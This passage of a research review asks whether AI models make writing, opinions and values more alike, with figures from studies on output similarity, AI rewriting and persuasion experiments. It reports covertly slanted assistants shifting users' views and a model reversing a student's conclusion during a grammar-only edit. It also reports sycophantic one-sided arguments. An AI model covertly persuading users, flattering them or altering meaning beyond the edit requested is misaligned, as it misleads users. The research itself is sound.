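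The French case is about the spread of a common language, which may be the easiest kind of uniformity for schools to produce. Schools can test it, employers reward it, and it becomes more useful as more people learn it. But people can learn a common language without sharing an outlook, and they may still speak another language at home. By 2010, nearly 90% of Indonesians could speak the national language, but only 20% used it as their main language at home.

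## Do AI models, and people who write with them, say the same things?

AI models from different companies give unusually similar answers to open-ended questions, and people who let a model rewrite their text produce more similar writing. How much the content changes depends largely on how much of the writing they leave to the model. Unlike most studies of curricula, research on AI-written text usually measures variation directly, by comparing the texts with one another. However, this doesn't measure how much opinions vary.

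### How similar models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, had each model answer each request 50 times, and reported on 25 of the models in detail.

To score the answers, they used embeddings, the lists of numbers with which Adukia and Harrison compared textbooks. The cosine similarity of two lists, A and B, is

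(A · B) / (|A| |B|).

A score closer to 1 means the texts are more alike. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in their descriptions of a line of phone cases.

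Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, far below 0.8, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this range is just a guide to the scale. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a language, and usually a format, so they will score fairly high even if they have nothing else in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026).

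| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| Same request, all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | not given | at least 61% |

A score of 0.8 is much less impressive compared with the second row than with the first. But the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity is real.

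The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label 2,150 answers from the original study by content, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. The answers were even more concentrated than two equal clusters would be, although there were also many rarer comparisons. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody knows how many people would do so today if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI models.

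Models also remain partly distinguishable. Out of the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a request, the 50 most similar came from about eight models. Those 50 would all come from one model if every model wrote in its own way, and from about 25 × (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) ≈ 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, because any one answer would then have a 0.96 chance of coming from a model other than a given one.

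### What a similarity score leaves out

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar the two answers were in each of 90 pairs. Embedding similarity scores had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, but only 0.14 with their ratings of similarity in form, such as length and the use of lists. Matching the two answers sentence by sentence gave a higher correlation with the meaning ratings, 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated it only 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

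Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. A letter in favor of a new airport and a letter against it can get a high similarity score because both discuss flights, noise and jobs. Polishing both letters with the same model would probably raise the score without changing either writer's mind. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two texts make the same claim, and even weaker evidence that their writers share a belief.

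To separate content from form, Qiu and colleagues compared 18 recent models on 25 measures. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within),

where the three D's are the average distances between random answers, between different models' answers to the same request, and between one model's own answers to it. N is 1 if switching models changes an answer no more than asking the same model again. It is 0 if different models' answers are as far apart as random ones. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison of 15 openly available models released between 2024 and 2026.

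| Measure | N | Change in distance between models, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.91 | −10% |
| Content matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 | +10% |
| Exact wording | 0.34 | +1% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.33 | +78% |
| How answers end | 0.10 | +169% |

Models make broadly similar points in different words. Since 2024 their answers have moved closer in overall subject matter but further apart in the specific points they make. Each model also repeats itself more than it did then. Of the 22 measures of this that changed significantly, 17 showed more repetition. So a person who always uses the same model probably gets less variety than two years ago. Qiu and colleagues studied mostly smaller models, and the largest ones may behave differently.

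### Models compared with people

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) includes the human comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an everyday object, write a chain of words in which each follows from the last, and name ten unrelated words. The main comparison used only seven models, each from a different company, so that near-copies would not inflate the similarity. The table shows average distance, which is 1 minus the similarity score.

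| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but their answers were more like one another's and often used the same words. Style can't explain all of the similarity. When Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word answers to the first test, which leave little room for differences in phrasing, the models' answers were still more alike, with a distance of 0.71 between models and 0.85 between people.

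In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared arguments on contested questions, which reveal more about politics and morality than unusual uses for a fork do. They took 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates and had models from five companies answer the same questions. They also used longer essays from the magazine Boston Review. An AI judge identified each essay's main argument and decided which arguments substantially overlapped. On a test sample, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

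An argument is more likely to have a match in a large group than in a small one, so Kim and colleagues calculated how often it would be unique in a sample of the same size, usually five. If a debate has *n* essays and *d* of the others share an essay's argument, the chance that none of them appears with it in a sample of *m* is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With nine writers and one match, a sample of five gives 35/70, so the argument counts as 50% unique.

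| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments for the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays that take a strong side on a yes-or-no question | 76.1% | 63.4% |

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended keeping essential hygiene while giving up on total sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did. Others wrote about how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures, or about religious rituals of purification.

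The gap between models and ordinary people is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The New York Times invited its writers, and an editor who wants a debate has good reason to invite people who disagree. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative main argument, so two models that gave varied answers would look identical if their most common argument was the same. Even so, the difference between 3.4% and 65.3% is very large, and it concerns what the essays argue, which embedding scores often miss.

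### When users ask for variety

Prompting can make models' answers more varied, but getting them to vary as much as people's is harder. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and offered them $200 for the highest score. The average distance between models' answers on the unusual uses test rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 for people. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of creative prompting, reports a similar pattern. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' solutions still had much in common and leaned heavily toward digital technology.

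Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers they could not classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled.

Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that were as different as possible. The share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model, and Google's Gemini exceeded the human writers' 65%. But a typical model still covered only about half of the human writers' arguments, and many of its new arguments were ones that none of those writers had made. Together, the five models covered 98% of the arguments that several people shared, but only 68% of those that a single person made. Someone who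 asks a model for every side of a question will therefore get the popular arguments, and is most likely to miss those that only one person would make.

### Why models' answers are alike

Researchers have suggested three main causes, and have tested only one of them at all closely.

Models from different companies may give similar answers because the companies collect much of their training text from the same places. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points in particular to collections that draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as well as to similar model designs and training methods. The explanation based on shared text is plausible, but none of these studies tested it properly by training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text. Wenger and Kenett offer a small clue, finding that five versions of Meta's Llama gave answers about as far apart (0.441) as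 those of models from different companies (0.445). That would make sense if most of the similarity came from something that all the companies share. But the comparison had almost no chance of detecting a small difference.

Preference training can make models more alike even if neither company copies the other, because raters may favor typical answers and training then makes these answers more common. If two models each give one popular answer half the time and each of five others 10% of the time, they give the same answer 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 30% of the time. If preference training then makes the popular answer four times as likely relative to each of the others in both models, its share rises to 80%, each of the others falls to 4%, and the chance that the two models agree rises to 65%.

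Qiu and colleagues came closest to testing this by comparing two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after successive stages of training. After the models had learned from example answers, the average embedding distance between them was 0.252. Preference training cut it to 0.172, and a final stage brought it to 0.164. The initial training text was already fixed, so it can't explain the change. The wording and specific content of the answers also converged, while headings and opening phrases grew further apart. This is decent evidence that preference training makes content more alike, but it comes from two models. The Allen Institute for AI developed both training procedures, so overlapping preference data might explain some of the convergence.

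There is also evidence that typical answers get better ratings. Kim and colleagues report that evaluators standing in for human preferences favored common arguments and AI-written essays. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer or pair of answers, and found that automated raters matched human ratings less closely where people disagreed with one another. A company that trains a model on such ratings may be teaching it a single standard of quality, although people have several.

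**Training on other models' output.** A model trained on text from another company's model will pick up some of that model's habits. Jiang and colleagues mention this and shared data sources as possible explanations for the similarity between companies' models, but could not test them because companies keep training details secret. The review by Sourati and colleagues cites experiments in which training on AI-written text reduced the variety of a model's language. Those experiments looked at variety within a single model, so they don't show how much of the similarity between companies' models comes from training on each other's output.

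### What happens when a model rewrites people's text

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which some writers of short stories could get ideas from a language model. Their stories were more creative than those of people who wrote alone, but more similar to one another.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. Their study of more than 880,000 texts appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They scored Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts for the complexity of the writing, and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month. The variance declined in all three after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

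Other things changed after 2022, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI was responsible. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, but it fell almost three times as fast afterward. A higher share of AI-written text predicted lower variance in later months in the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not in the news articles. The Reddit result is rather fragile, because the researchers estimated effects at 20 monthly delays from only 83 months of data.

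Their rewriting experiment is more convincing. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT. This reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50%, so the typical distance from the average fell by about 11 to 29%. The rewrites seemed to keep the original meaning, as 87% of them had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with the original. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, computer models also became six percentage points less accurate at identifying writers' personal characteristics from their writing.

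*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models can change an essay's meaning when they revise it. The researchers took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision, and asked three newer models to revise the same first drafts. The students made small changes that took the essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved them in a common direction, often toward support for self-driving cars. The models did this even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After a grammar edit by Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the essay read "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

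This example suggests one reason why the two studies disagree. Swapping two nouns reverses a conclusion but hardly changes what a text is about, so its similarity score can stay very high. The tasks also differed. Sourati and colleagues mostly asked models for light polishing, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues also asked them to complete or expand essays, and these requests changed the content most. But embeddings partly reflect grammar and vocabulary, so some of the shared shift that Abdulhai and colleagues measured is probably stylistic.

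In the second experiment, the researchers asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people without access. The other 27 used it heavily, and their essays formed a tight, separate cluster. The share of heavy users' essays that took no clear side was 69% higher than among people who wrote without AI.

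The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion may have been happier to let the model write, and their essays would have been more neutral even without it. Heavy users also reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with their essays as other participants were. This suggests that at least some of the similarity was in the essays rather than in the people who wrote them. The study did not test whether anyone's opinion about money had changed.

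The consequences can still be serious when other people act on the text. Abdulhai and colleagues also studied about 9,000 papers submitted to a large AI conference, each with one human review and one that a detection tool classified as AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They focused less on clarity and importance, and more on reproducibility and whether the methods would work at a larger scale. Reviewers who use AI may already be more lenient, but a conference that relies on such reviews will still select different papers.

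### Whose style, and which signals, disappear

AI suggestions can make two groups' writing more alike by moving one group toward the other. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people from India and the United States write about topics from their own culture, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions narrowed the gap between the groups by leading Indian participants to adopt Western styles of writing, and they saved the Americans more effort. Measuring only how much the writing varied would not show which group had moved. Similarly, a national textbook that teaches a minority the majority's history might make students as alike as one that combines both histories.

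Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked which information about a writer gets lost in polishing. They had four small models polish thousands of messages that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility and politeness. A classifier, a program trained on human writing to rate these qualities, then scored both versions. They calculated how closely its scores correlated with the human ratings for each version, then divided the correlation for the polished messages by the one for the originals, so a result of 100% means that polishing lost nothing.

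| | Llama 3.1, which changed 36% of the words | Qwen3-14B, which changed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 42% | at least 94% |
| Politeness | 67% | at least 94% |
| Irony | 101% | at least 94% |

Llama also kept almost all the information about a message's topic and whether it was positive or negative. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the words but kept at least 89% of every social signal, so rewording alone does not explain the loss. Models remove hostility because users who ask for polish are asking for politeness. Training the classifier on polished messages instead recovered only 39% of the lost information about hostility. The rest was lost because openly hostile and mildly dismissive messages had become nearly identical.

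Chen and Chen found that polishing made messages at every level of distress sound more distressed, but it changed the calmest ones most, so the range shrank. This makes the writers harder to tell apart without making them calmer or kinder. If half the people on a platform polish their messages, a moderator who uses such a classifier to look for the most hostile tenth will find 73% of the hostile people who write unaided and only 6% of those who polish.

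### After people stop using ChatGPT

If similarity came only from the model's own words, it would disappear as soon as people wrote alone. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students over a week. On the first and last days everyone worked alone. On the five days in between, 31 of the students could use ChatGPT. Each day the students listed creative uses for an object and solved a product design problem. On day 30 they listed uses for one more object, a sponge. The table shows the average similarity of the uses they listed.

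| | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT made the students' ideas more creative while they used it, but this advantage had largely gone by day 7. Some of the similarity remained. The gap in similarity between the groups was about a quarter as large on day 7 as during use, and almost half as large on day 30.

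The evidence for persistence is suggestive at best. Another measure in the same study, the area over which each group's ideas spread, did not differ between groups on day 7 but clearly differed on day 30. The objects also changed from day to day, and some allow more variety than others. Liu and colleagues report that the day 30 difference in the table is highly significant, but the 465 pairs come from only 31 students and are not independent observations. If the significance test treated them as independent, it overstated the evidence.

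*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. Participants who received strategies for generating ideas from a model had less varied ideas both while they used it and afterward. A likely explanation is that people who work with a model for a while may pick up its method, such as running through the same few categories of use for any object, and keep applying it on their own. Students can similarly carry exam techniques from one test to the next without changing their minds about the subject.

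## Do AI models move users' opinions and values closer together?

Researchers have repeatedly shifted people's opinions with models they had set to favor one side, and some of these shifts lasted at least two weeks. Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also moved people's priorities in a common direction, but only briefly, and they did not make people's rankings of values detectably more alike. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show how years of everyday use affect a whole population.

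### Writing assistants that favor one side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, powered by GPT-3, that offered to finish their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed GPT-3 to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

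In a survey afterward, 45% of participants who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favorable assistant moved average opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

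The rise from 35% to 45% in the share of people who think social media is good is a persuasion rate of about 15%, roughly twice the median for China's new textbooks. But the survey came just after the writing task, while the Chinese students answered long after their lessons. The favorable assistant also made people's views slightly less alike. The chance that two people picked at random disagree about whether social media is good rises from about 46% to 50%, because a minority view moved closer to an even split.

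Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions in advance. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did in the second of two later experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those whose assistant favored testing ended up nearly half a point more favorable to it on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments in a list had a smaller effect. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, yet their attitudes shifted too.

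In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted from their earlier opinions in the direction of the slant, and the control group did not.

The abstract of the preprint *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes users' attitudes as having "converged" toward the AI's position. This means that the average attitude moved toward that position, which does not necessarily bring users closer to one another.

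### When warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterward. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a pointed warning more effective in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They asked 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, to discuss it with a version of ChatGPT instructed to change their mind. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read that the model was biased against their party and saw a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%).

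The warned participants wrote more and argued more, which may explain why this warning worked. It gave them a reason to resist, and a chatbot that openly disagrees gives them something to argue with, while a writing assistant offers a sentence they can simply accept. A vaguer message, which mentioned bias without saying whom it favored, reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan messages did.

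Partisan warnings could also move groups' opinions further apart if only one side hears or believes them. Republicans who saw no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

Even without a warning, the conversations moved some people who had started with similar views further apart. About 34% of those who had strongly held a misconception abandoned it completely, while the others still agreed with it at least a little.

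### Chatbots that argue about right and wrong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five-minute chats could change moral judgments. The 53 participants, mostly students in Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to persuade them to change their ratings. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

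The chatbot pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The table shows the average ratings of the 26 people whom it pushed in both directions.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts where the chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Acts where the chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
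| Acts that participants did not discuss | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The gap between the first two rows fell from 4.3 points to 2.3. The researchers designed the chatbot's instructions to produce this convergence, and they could presumably have widened the gap by telling it to push users toward the ends of the scale instead.

Some of the convergence might have happened anyway. People who give an unusually low rating once tend to give a higher one next time, even if nobody has argued with them. The steady average in the last row can't rule this out, because the changes in high and low ratings would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out, but the sample is small.

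The study's title mentions values, but participants rated particular acts, so their ratings are closer to attitudes than to values. Their views on how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured people's more general moral leanings. They built one model that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences, and each of their 124 participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two. The researchers used each person's pattern of answers to estimate how strongly that person leaned toward rules and, separately, toward consequences.

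The two groups started alike, and each moved toward its own model's principles. Right after the discussions, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning toward rules and 0.98 in their leaning toward consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, although the gap on rules had shrunk by about two-fifths. Participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

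This is strong evidence that a model can influence moral reasoning, and an example of AI making people *less* alike. If half a population used each model and views within each half stayed as varied as before, a gap of *d* standard deviations between the halves' average views would increase the overall variance by a fraction *d*²/4. That is about 20% for a gap of 0.90 and about 7% for a gap of 0.53.

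### An ordinary conversation about a dilemma

Most people talk to models that nobody has instructed to persuade them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) came closest to testing this kind of use in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They preregistered their questions and methods and recruited 200 American adults.

Participants read three real dilemmas from Reddit and wrote advice to each poster. Every dilemma set personal interests against ties to other people. In one, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. After responding to each dilemma, participants filled in one of three parts of a standard values questionnaire, rating how much they resembled the people described in short portraits, none of which appeared twice. The researchers had checked with a separate group of 100 people that the three parts gave similar results.

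Everyone worked without AI on the first and third dilemmas. Before writing about the second, 150 participants chatted with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 per model) for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help participants think, without recommending a choice or promoting any value. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

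Some people rate every value highly. To isolate priorities, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They then combined the values into four groups: openness to change (O), self-enhancement, such as achievement and power (E), conservation, such as security and tradition (C), and self-transcendence, such as concern for others (T). Their main measure, personal focus, is

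(4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10.

The weights reflect the number of questions about each group of values. A positive score means someone puts personal interests ahead of social ones. All three models raised the score.

| | Rise in personal focus relative to the control group | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

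These are moderate shifts on a six-point questionnaire scale. They came mostly from higher scores for self-enhancement, and participants did not report caring much less about others. By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant.

The control group also read AI-written text, so the study measures what a conversation adds to reading and could miss any effect the two share. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time to think might explain some of the shift.

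These shifts may have faded faster than those in the two moral experiments, which lasted two weeks, because Rahman and colleagues' models did not argue for anything. Another possible reason is that Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues later asked about the same cases people had discussed, while Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions, so participants could not simply repeat an earlier answer. A chat might change someone's view of one case for weeks but their general priorities for only a few minutes.

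### Closer in strength but not in order

A common shift toward personal focus changes the average but doesn't show whether people became more alike, so Rahman and colleagues also measured spread. They calculated how far each person's four scores were from the average scores of the others in the same group. They then separated the direction of people's priorities (which values they put ahead of others) from the strength (how far ahead).

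Suppose Ana puts concern for others first and Ben puts personal success first. The table gives their scores relative to their own averages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: concern for others, personal success | +1.5, −1.5 | +1.0, −1.0 |
| Ben: concern for others, personal success | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| Difference in the strength of their priorities | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Distance between them on each value | 2.0 | 1.5 |

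Ana's priorities have become milder, so the difference in strength has halved. She and Ben still rank the two values in opposite orders and could give opposite advice about the job offer.

The study found a similar pattern. The next table shows how much spread changed in the three chat groups relative to the control group, as a percentage of the starting spread.

| Spread in | Right after the chat | After the third dilemma |
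|---|---|---|
| Whole profiles | −10% (not significant) | −27% |
| Direction of priorities | +18% | −5% (not significant) |
| Strength of priorities | −11% (not significant) | −39% |

Right after the chats, people's priorities varied more in direction than before, although this is one of several comparisons and could be due to chance. The large fall in how much their strength varied came later, after the shift in the average had disappeared. Rahman and colleagues correctly conclude that participants did not converge on a common ranking, but participants' profiles as a whole did end up closer together, which is still a form of homogenization.

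The finding on strength needs replication. It held in several checks, including five other measures of whole-profile spread. But about half of the fall in that spread came from the control group, whose profiles became more varied between the first and third dilemmas. There is also no obvious reason why a conversation should reduce spread only one task later.

The written advice did not detectably converge either. People reused words and ideas from their own chats, but those chats differed from one another. The test used embeddings, which mostly capture what a text is about, and the researchers did not score which choice the advice favored. If the chats had led more people to recommend taking the job, this analysis could have missed it.

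### What 200 people could have missed

A study needs more people to detect a change in spread than in an average. For the direction of priorities, the reported estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in spread from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 13%. People's rankings could therefore have become a fifth less varied without the study detecting it.

The comparisons for individual models were also imprecise. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini alone, the study could reliably detect a change in the spread of whole profiles only if it was at least about 25% of the starting level. The smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting a 5% change would take about 25 times as many people, or 5,000. A 5% change would be hard to notice in any one group of friends, but it could matter if it happened across a whole country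 and grew each year.

### When a chatbot agrees with its user

Chatbots often flatter people and support what they already think, which researchers call sycophancy. This might drive people apart, since users on opposite sides would each hear that they were right.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that chatting with an AI model moved people's decisions closer together. The study gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with the model before deciding. The model gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, chatting narrowed the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the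 result, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the narrowing to the useful information that even a flattering adviser passes on. The gap narrowed more when the model stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. In tasks with a correct answer, the chats also made people more accurate. If two people miscalculate in opposite directions, learning the right answer brings them together, and few would object to that. But the gap narrowed by a similar amount in tasks that depended on people's own preferences, where there is no right answer.

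When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, it did less to bring people closer together, but it still did not drive them apart compared with not chatting. A smaller experiment with 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), also suggests that disagreement moves people more than agreement does. After talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59% of participants changed their opinion, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

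Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence that ordinary AI advice can bring people closer together. But they measured the gap between two averages, so people within each camp could have become more varied. They also studied decisions, and people may be more willing to change an investment than a political conviction. They cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarized political issues.

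### Whose values models express

If everyday use does move people in a common direction, the models' own leanings may determine that direction. Rahman and colleagues summarize many audits in which researchers gave models value questionnaires or cultural dilemmas. Commercial models' answers were usually closest to the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. This mostly held even when researchers reworded the questions, translated them or asked a model to play a different person. In real conversations, the values a model expresses also depend on the task and partly mirror the user's.

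Asking a model to speak for another group helps only partly. Sourati and colleagues cite studies in which the answers captured the group's average view but not its range of views, and sometimes repeated outsiders' stereotypes of the group. Suppose 60% of a country's people support a policy, and a model asked to speak as one of its citizens always supports it. The model's answer matches the majority view, but someone who asked 100 times would never see the views of the other 40%.

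Models may lean to one side in domestic politics too. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that finds a left-wing slant in models' answers about American political issues. *IssueBench* (2025) measures such slants in responses to realistic requests for writing help. It combines 212 political issues with 3,916 templates taken from real conversations to make almost 2.5 million prompts.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three models could have moved people toward personal focus because the models lean Western, and personal focus is stronger in Western countries. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. A conversation about what someone should do may naturally focus on what that person wants, whatever culture the model's training data came from.

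All their participants were also American, so the study can't show whether AI use brings countries closer together. That would happen only if people in countries further from the model's values moved more. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found a similar effect on writing style, with Indian participants moving toward Western styles, but nobody has shown this effect on values.

### From single users to whole populations

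People also talk to one another after using AI, which can change how far its influence spreads. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment on American policy issues in which some participants reflected with the help of an AI model before a group discussion. Discussion reduced the variance of opinions in every condition, but most among those who had prepared with AI. Individuals' opinions moved about equally far in every condition, by 0.73 to 0.79 points on average, so measuring only how far individuals moved would not have revealed the AI's effect.

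A model's influence may also depend on the makeup of the group. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports computer simulations in which neutral models influenced groups less than models that adapted to each user and then agreed or disagreed with that user. Neutral models had more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, perhaps because they introduced a view that members would not otherwise have heard. The people were simulated, so these results are hypotheses to test on real people.

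A shift that disappears by the next task could still matter if people consult a model before most of their important decisions, because they would make each decision in the few minutes when the shift is strongest. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. In its own experiment, participants felt closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and told it more about themselves. This familiarity could make them either easier to influence or more skeptical. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did.

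To test for a lasting effect on a population, researchers would need to follow thousands of people for months, have some of them go without AI, and measure how they rank their values as well as their average scores. They would also need to compare countries, since people could become more alike within each country while the countries stayed just as far apart.

So far, the evidence is stronger for the danger of deliberate steering than for users' views gradually becoming more alike. A provider that quietly set a popular model to favor one side could probably change many users' opinions, and most users might not notice. But rival models with opposite slants could leave a population more divided.

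## Where the comparison between a textbook and an AI model holds and where it fails

Textbooks and AI models both put similar content in front of a very large number of people. But schools make students read a textbook and test them on it, while most people consult a model when and about whatever they like. Some of these differences suggest that models would make values more alike than textbooks do, and others suggest the opposite. Some also shrink when a government brings one company's model into its schools.

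### Nine differences

The table compares a textbook approved by a central authority with a general chatbot that people use by choice.

| Feature | Textbook | Chatbot | Is the chatbot more or less likely to make people alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | School requires it | User decides | Less |
| Ease of leaving | Hard without changing schools | Easy | Less, but rivals are similar |
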